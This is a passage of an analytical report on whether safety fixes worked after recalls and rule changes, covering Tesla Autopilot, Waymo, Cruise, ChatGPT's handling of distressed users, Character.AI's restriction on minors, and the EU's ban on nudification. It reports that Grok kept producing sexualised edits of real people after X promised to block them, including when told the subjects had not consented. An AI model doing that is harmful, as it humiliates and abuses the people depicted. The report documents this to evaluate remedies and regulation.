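| Alerts are not prominent enough | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

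All five concern the driver's use of Autopilot, and none changes how the car detects obstacles or chooses its path. Drivers lost little function. Attentive drivers got more alerts, and inattentive ones could lose Autopilot for a week. Tesla designed Autosteer for controlled-access highways, yet drivers could still use it elsewhere. Blocking it on other roads would have been much stricter, but would have removed a feature many owners used.

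The investigation lasted 28 months before Tesla filed the recall on 12 December 2023. The update was quicker. Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025) lists 1,917,593 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (94.4%) as updated by the second quarter of 2024. *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) puts the total at 2,007,492 by the end of 2025, which left 23,728 cars without the remedy two years after the recall.

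### NHTSA's review of the Tesla remedy

In April 2024, NHTSA closed the original investigation and opened a recall query into the remedy. Its letter to Tesla the following month counts 20 crashes of cars that already had the update:

- nine in which the car hit a vehicle, object or person in its path
- six in which the car lost grip on a slippery road
- five in which the driver accidentally overrode the steering, which switched off Autosteer but left cruise control running

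The original investigation had identified the same three types of crash. The optional setting addresses the third, but it was off by default in cars that received the update after sale. Drivers had to turn it on in a menu, and they could turn it off again, even while driving.

The 20 crashes show that the remedy didn't prevent every crash of these types, but not whether such crashes became rarer, because the letter gives no mileage and no comparable count from before the update. NHTSA's own test is more informative because it doesn't depend on how far people drove. Its engineers could find no difference between the old and new software in how the warnings began when the cabin camera was covered, although the result reveals little about cars whose camera had a clear view. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had "tried to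 do the least possible remedy".

NHTSA also asked whether the remedy would last. Tesla had already changed the sensitivity of the checks that follow activation. Unlike a replacement brake, a software remedy can be weakened in two million cars by a later update, and the company can do this without announcing it. A regulator that approves a retrofit therefore has to keep track of later versions too.

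Tesla had separately released updates to reduce skids on wet roads and high-speed collisions in turn-only lanes. NHTSA had raised both problems before the recall, and it asked why Tesla had left those updates out of the remedy. The updates may have improved safety more than the warnings did, but they make the effect of the warnings harder to isolate.

By early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening the review, NHTSA had apparently neither closed it nor published a conclusion on whether the remedy worked.

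### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo had to change how its cars behaved, because they have no driver to warn. In Texas, as elsewhere in the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and stay stopped. Some Waymo cars stopped, then drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a bad interaction between an existing feature and a software update. The feature kept the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The update, dated 20 August 2025, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The software could then classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, causing the car to move off.

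The remedy stops the car from ranking "don't block other vehicles" above "stay stopped for a school bus". This resembles a rule placed above the prediction system, but Waymo doesn't specify in the filing whether it also retrained that system. The company mentions other improvements around school buses without describing them. The remedy probably made the car only slightly less useful, since a car that waits longer might occasionally hold up a bus, but Waymo gives no figures.

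Waymo moved much faster than Tesla. Waymo says the first known case of one of its cars driving past a stopped school bus was on 22 September 2025. It identified the cause in October, decided on 30 October to release a fix outside its normal schedule, and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, after a review that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, its Safety Board decided to call this a recall. *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that Waymo believed the updates had meaningfully improved performance.

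Several organisations counted the incidents in different ways, and their counts overlap.

| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Citations linked to the defect, 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 |
| Austin school district | Violations reported by late November 2025 | 19 |
| Atlanta public schools | Violations | 6 |
| NHTSA | Incidents in its first investigation | Total confidential, but most came after 17 November 2025 |

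Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter from the Austin school district's lawyer saying that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about software updates. Waymo did not finish updating its cars until 17 November, so some of the five may have involved the old software.

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigator, the car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt.

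The new software had apparently not determined for itself whether the school bus's signals were on, and the human assistant backing it up then got the answer wrong. Giving school buses stricter priority does not help if the car accepts a false report that the signals are off. The remedy would have needed to cover the assistant's training and view of the scene as well as the driving software. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the same bus. The law applies to them and to Waymo alike, though the comparison may make Waymo look no worse than other drivers.

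In November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. However, incidents can occur without citations, as in the first case in Waymo's own filing, which the company found by monitoring its cars.

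So the update didn't end the violations, and NHTSA keeps the figures needed to tell whether it made them rarer confidential. Suppose, as an invented example, that there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before 17 November and 30 afterwards. If the 30 happened over the 16 weeks to early March, the weekly rate fell by about 16%. If they happened over the 50 weeks to the start of the query, it fell by 73%. With 60 later incidents in 16 weeks, it would have risen by 69%. Most incidents came after the update in all three cases, even though the rate fell in two and rose in the other.

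### Stopping the cars instead

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, then dragged her about 6 metres as it tried to pull over. On 24 October, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise paused its driverless service nationwide two days later.

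In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. The fault resembled Waymo's in that a car followed a normally sensible rule about getting out of the way when it should have stayed put. Cruise's pause immediately removed the risk from its driverless cars, but only by stopping the entire service. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, while that service was still paused, so the repaired software was never tested in the same way as Waymo's.

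Waymo has used a narrower version of this approach. In June 2026 it recalled 3,871 vehicles that might enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed. NHTSA reports that the company restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. According to the recall notice *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway service on 25 June, 12 days after NHTSA received the recall report. Passengers briefly lost some routes but could still use the service elsewhere.

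Austin's schools wanted a similar restriction that would keep Waymo cars off the road while students were travelling to and from school. In an email on 24 November 2025, an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had done this or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo cars were evidently driving at those hours in January, because one passed the bus at 7:55 am. A temporary halt at school times would have prevented that incident regardless of what the software or the remote assistant did.

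A halt is temporary, however, and the company still has to decide when the software is good enough to resume. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The freeway problem closely resembles the one from June, so the June update probably didn't handle every kind of closure.

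### Why the numbers afterwards are hard to read

The obvious test of a remedy is to compare the rates before and after:

crash rate = crashes with the system in use ÷ miles driven with the system in use

NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly Autopilot mileage, separately for cars with and without the remedy, but has not published a crash rate per mile. If mileage rose by half while crashes stayed at 20, the rate would have fallen by a third. Waymo's driverless fleet grew by 46% between the school-bus recall and the November 2026 recalls, so an unchanged rate per car would have produced 46% more incidents.

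Total mileage is only a rough guide, because a car on a freeway at midnight meets no school buses. It would be more useful to count how often Waymo's cars encounter stopped school buses. These encounters depend on the route and time of day, and almost disappear during the summer holidays. Those holidays make up a good part of the period since March in which Waymo says it received no citations.

Tesla's remedy also changes who uses the system. A week's suspension takes Autopilot away from the least attentive drivers. If one of them then crashes while driving manually, that crash doesn't count as an Autopilot crash, so the Autopilot crash rate can fall even if those drivers are no safer. Comparing updated cars with cars still waiting for the update doesn't isolate the remedy's effect either, because the two groups also differed in hardware. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver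 Misuse of Autosteer* says that cars with a cabin camera and newer Autopilot hardware were among the first to receive the update.

Reporting also changes, because schools and reporters find more cases once they know what to look for. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) opened the first investigation based on one media report, although Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and the agency thought earlier incidents were likely. Austin's buses also have cameras that record passing vehicles, and a city without them would report fewer violations by the same cars.

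Companies can also withhold details. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash in Missouri. Tesla confirmed in a filing that driver assistance was on but redacted other information, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a remedy should have prevented such a crash.

Even complete records would contain few violations. Waymo counted 12 citations in about seven weeks. Suppose the next seven weeks, with the same exposure, had brought only six. If the true rate hadn't changed, six or fewer of those 18 citations would still have fallen in the second period by chance about 12% of the time. A fix that halves the violations could therefore be hard to distinguish from chance for months. By the rule of three, a short record with no violations is also weak evidence.

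Companies could learn more about whether a recall worked by updating cars in random order. Waymo took 12 days to update its fleet and Tesla took months, so in both cases some cars ran the new software while others still ran the old. Random order would make the two groups comparable until the rollout ended. Twelve days is too short to learn much about rare crashes, but warnings are frequent enough that a company could measure whether drivers respond to them sooner, which is what Tesla's remedy was supposed to achieve.

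## Did stricter rules for chatbots and image generators take hold?

A company that tightens the rules for a chatbot can mostly choose what to publish, whereas carmakers have to file public recall reports. Nearly all the figures on how ChatGPT's treatment of distressed users changed therefore come from OpenAI. Character.AI, which restricted minors' access to its chatbots, seems to have published even less. There is more outside evidence about Grok because journalists and regulators tested its image generator themselves.

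| Product | Main change | Time taken | Evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Further training for conversations with distressed users | Seven weeks between the two versions compared | 65–80% fewer poor answers, by OpenAI's estimate |
| Character.AI | No open-ended chat for under-18s | 27 days from announcement to deadline | Apparently no figures on minors who still get in |
| Grok | Block on editing real people into revealing clothing | About three weeks from the launch of image editing | Fewer images from the public account, but 45 of 55 test requests still worked |

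### ChatGPT and users in distress

In August 2025, a family sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to a teenager's suicide. The quickest change that followed did not alter the models' weights. In September, OpenAI announced that it would soon send conversations showing signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI had found in tests that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to trick. Anthropic's fallback for Fable 5 instead sends risky requests to a less capable model.

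In the October update, OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal answers and others by rating the model's answers. If a user says they prefer talking to ChatGPT to talking to people, the new model should encourage them to keep up their friendships. If a user believes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts, it should respond kindly without confirming the belief. OpenAI also made crisis hotlines easier to access and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions.

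In January 2026, OpenAI began using an age-prediction system that estimates from a person's account and behaviour whether they are under 18. ChatGPT applies stricter limits to probable minors, and adults it misjudges can prove their age. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes a related setting that makes the chatbot more cautious about gore, dangerous viral challenges, and sexual or violent roleplay. OpenAI can therefore tighten a requirement for some users without imposing it on everyone.

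### How OpenAI measured the October update

OpenAI measured poor answers by estimating their share in real traffic, asking clinicians to rate answers, and running automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each type.

| Type of conversation | Fall in poor answers, real traffic | Fall in poor answers, clinicians' ratings | Automated test, August version | Automated test, October version |
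|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, while the other two columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5. Some of the improvement the clinicians saw may therefore have come from GPT-5 itself and not from the October update, so their ratings are not a direct check on the other two measures.

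The experts also agreed with one another on only 71–77% of the answers, which limits how strict a requirement anyone could enforce. If a regulator demanded that 99% of answers be acceptable, their disagreements would make it very hard to tell whether ChatGPT had met the threshold.

The automated scores probably overstate the improvement. OpenAI explains in its addendum on the update that it built the new tests for emotional reliance and mental health around cases where its existing models weren't yet giving ideal responses. Suppose two equally good models each fail 10% of requests at random, independently of each other. On a test made only of the first model's failures, the first would score zero and the second about 90%. OpenAI's tests were surely less skewed than that, but the same effect would make an old model look worse than it was. The smallest gain was on suicide and self-harm, which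 OpenAI had been testing for longer.

The traffic estimates come closest to measuring what happened to users, but they depend on first finding the relevant conversations. These are rare: about 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, even an accurate detector can flag more irrelevant messages than relevant ones. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives and that small differences in method can change the results a lot.

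OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Although such conversations are rare, a 65% fall in poor answers would matter a great deal to that many people, even if the true reduction were somewhat smaller.

Long conversations are a particular concern because a model's safeguards can weaken as they go on. OpenAI says its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. In May 2026, the company also described safety summaries, which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks of self-harm or harm to others that only become clear over time. In internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without the summaries, which suggests that they reduced ChatGPT's usefulness only slightly.

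No outside researchers seem to have compared the August and October versions of ChatGPT. Researchers can send ChatGPT their own test conversations, but only OpenAI can count poor answers in users' real conversations.

Some subscribers complained in September 2025 that ChatGPT was moving their conversations away from GPT-4o, the model they had chosen. These complaints are an unclear measure of lost usefulness. Some came from people who found the replacement colder, and the new rules on emotional reliance were meant to address, among other things, users' strong attachment to one model. But a novelist writing a sad scene could have the same complaint without being at risk. OpenAI's October figures don't include how often the new model treats such users as if they were in distress.

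### Character.AI's restriction on minors

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, many of them created by other users. Bloomberg's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that families had filed a growing number of lawsuits over the previous year, including a wrongful death suit by the family of a 14-year-old boy.

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. It first limited them to two hours a day and planned to reduce that over the following weeks (Fortune, 2025). The removal began in the United States on 24 November and then spread to other regions, according to TechPlugged's *Character.ai launches Stories as it limits open ended chat*. Character.AI offered teenagers a more structured format called Stories instead.

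Character.AI restricted minors' access instead of relying on a safer model. That makes more sense if the problem is the product's normal use. A classifier can flag a message about suicide, but it's much harder to identify when hours of friendly conversation with a character become harmful. Removing the feature for minors avoids having to make that judgment about them, but it doesn't protect vulnerable adults, and it takes the feature away from teenagers who were using it harmlessly to write stories. The company apologised to its younger users for removing it.

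The restriction only works if the company can tell who is under 18. Under the earlier system, users typed in a date of birth and could easily enter a false one, according to Hwb, the Welsh government's education site. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* reports that the company was replacing this with its own age model and outside tools such as Persona. If those were not enough, it might use facial recognition or official identity documents, according to TechBriefly (2025).

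Age checks make the same two kinds of error as a safety classifier. Suppose a service has 900,000 adult users and 100,000 minors, and its age model identifies 90% of the minors but also flags 5% of the adults. Then 10,000 minors keep their access, and 45,000 adults have to prove their age or lose the feature. A stricter model would catch more minors, but more adults would have to provide a face scan or a passport.

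Child safety advocates praised the restriction, but Bloomberg also reported doubts about the age checks and about whether an age limit would deal with the wider harms of chatbots. Character.AI apparently hasn't published comparable error rates, so outsiders can't tell how many minors still use open-ended chat. eSafety, the Australian online safety regulator, tells parents that under-18s can no longer use it, but this describes the company's rule, not a test of whether the rule works. Even a perfect check would only measure what happens on Character.AI, so a teenager who moved to a less careful service would count as a success.

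### California's companion-chatbot law

California's governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, in the same month as Character.AI's announcement. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and has no exemption for chatbots already in use. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services, and must publish details of it. They must also disclose that a chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human.

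The law requires more of operators when they know a user is a minor. At least every three hours, the chatbot must remind the user to take a break and that it isn't human. The operator must also take reasonable steps to stop it from producing sexually explicit images for the user. These rules mostly require changes to the software around the model, which a developer could make without retraining.

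Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat, which California's SB 243 does not require. The lawsuits probably had more influence than the law, since a company can send every required reminder and still be sued after a death. SB 243 also lets people sue over violations that injure them, for at least $1,000 per violation.

From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. These will be the first public figures, but they will be hard to interpret because a rise in referrals could mean that more users were in distress or that the chatbot had become better at detecting it.

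### Grok's images of real people

In late December 2025, X, the social network owned by the same group as xAI, let Grok edit pictures. Users could post a photo of someone and publicly ask Grok to undress that person. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire" and 81% of these people appeared to be women.

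Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated this number of sexualised images of children from a sample, so "at least" is too definite. It is still a very large number for a feature that was only days old.

X first limited image editing by Grok's public account to paying subscribers, then on 14 January announced a stricter measure for everyone. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) quotes X as saying it had stopped "the Grok account" from editing images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". That wording is narrower than the headline. The Grok account replies to posts on X, but people can also use Grok privately, and the quoted announcement did not promise the same block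 everywhere.

In a Reuters test, nine reporters uploaded photos of themselves in ordinary clothes and asked Grok to undress them or put them in provocative poses, often adding that the person in the photo hadn't consented. Grok carried out 45 of 55 requests in the first round, from 14 to 16 January, according to dev.ua's *Despite Mask's promises, Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people*. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* adds that Grok edited photos even after reporters described the people in them as victims of abuse.

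The first round began on the day of X's announcement, so Reuters may have made some requests before the change fully took effect. Reuters also had no earlier results for the same prompts, so its test can't show how much the restrictions helped. But 82% is far too high for a few unlucky prompts to explain. Euronews (2026) reports that AI Forensics, too, could still generate sexualised images of people a week after the announcement.

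The restrictions had an effect on Grok's public posts. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* says the Grok account was no longer producing "the same flood" of sexualised images. A picture posted under someone's own photo can humiliate them in front of people they know, and a private image can do the same harm if the user later shares it.

The later evidence is weaker than it looks. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on Grok's platform. This shows a failure to remove images but not necessarily a failure of the filter, since old images can stay up after a platform blocks new ones. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) repeated Reuters' finding that Grok was still producing such images, but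 it apparently included no new test.

### Regulators moved more slowly than X

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, two days before X announced its block. Ofcom (2026) called the change "a welcome development" but kept investigating. The timing suggests that official pressure helped bring about the block, although X was also facing public criticism in many countries.

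The News International reports that nine months later the case was still open and Ofcom was deciding whether X had broken the law. The investigation had already led to one retrofit. Ofcom found that some users who hadn't verified their age could still see pornography on X, and the company changed its systems to prevent this. Ofcom then narrowed the case to illegal content and complaints but continued to monitor the age checks.

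The European Commission was also investigating X under the Digital Services Act and had not reached a decision by early December. That law requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. She therefore asks whether Europe needed a new ban or just better enforcement of the law it had.

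That objection is weaker for small websites that sell undressed pictures, because the Digital Services Act mainly regulates platforms and such a site may never become large enough for its strictest duties. But the objection is strong for X, because the Commission already had a law that covered the problem and had not used it to reach a decision in almost a year.

### What the EU ban demands of existing systems

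Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

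Very few image generators are designed to make such images, but many can. The text adopted by the European Parliament and Council therefore also covers a general system if these images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Because both conditions must hold, a company can keep an existing model on the market by adding adequate safeguards around it.

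The European Union's recitals list safeguards that could count, including cleaned training data, refusal training, filters on requests and outputs, and abuse detection. None is compulsory, but the safeguards a provider uses must together match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the harm. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report. This suits software well, because users will keep finding ways around the original safeguards.

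| Existing system | Likely position under the ban |
|---|---|
| App meant to undress people without their consent | Illegal, whatever filters it adds |
| General image generator that readily makes nude pictures of real people | Illegal until it has adequate safeguards |
| The same generator with effective safeguards | Legal, if the provider also corrects reported misuse |
| Generator that puts real adults in bikinis without exposing intimate parts | Outside the ban |
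| Open-weight generator that makes such images only after significant technical modification | The release is probably legal, but using it for this purpose isn't |

As the fourth row shows, X's own rule is stricter than the EU's in one respect. X promised to block bikini edits, while the recitals exclude from the ban partial nudity that leaves the intimate parts covered. Some of the pictures Reuters obtained could therefore violate X's rule without violating the EU's ban. The EU's narrower definition protects harmless products, such as an app that shows customers how a swimsuit would look on them. X's block could prevent that use even when people upload their own photos.

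"Sufficiently reduce" sets no numerical threshold. A generator that refuses 99% of such requests might satisfy one regulator and not another, particularly as a user can try again. Testing is also legally risky, because a company that tries to make its model produce child abuse images may be committing a crime. The recitals allow such testing where national law provides a defence, so what a developer can safely test may depend on the country.

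Enforcement also depends on national authorities. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework.

The day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too soon to judge the law. But while X could block these edits and still have a social network, undressing sites have no other product, so their operators are unlikely to comply until an authority finds them or cuts off their access to European users.
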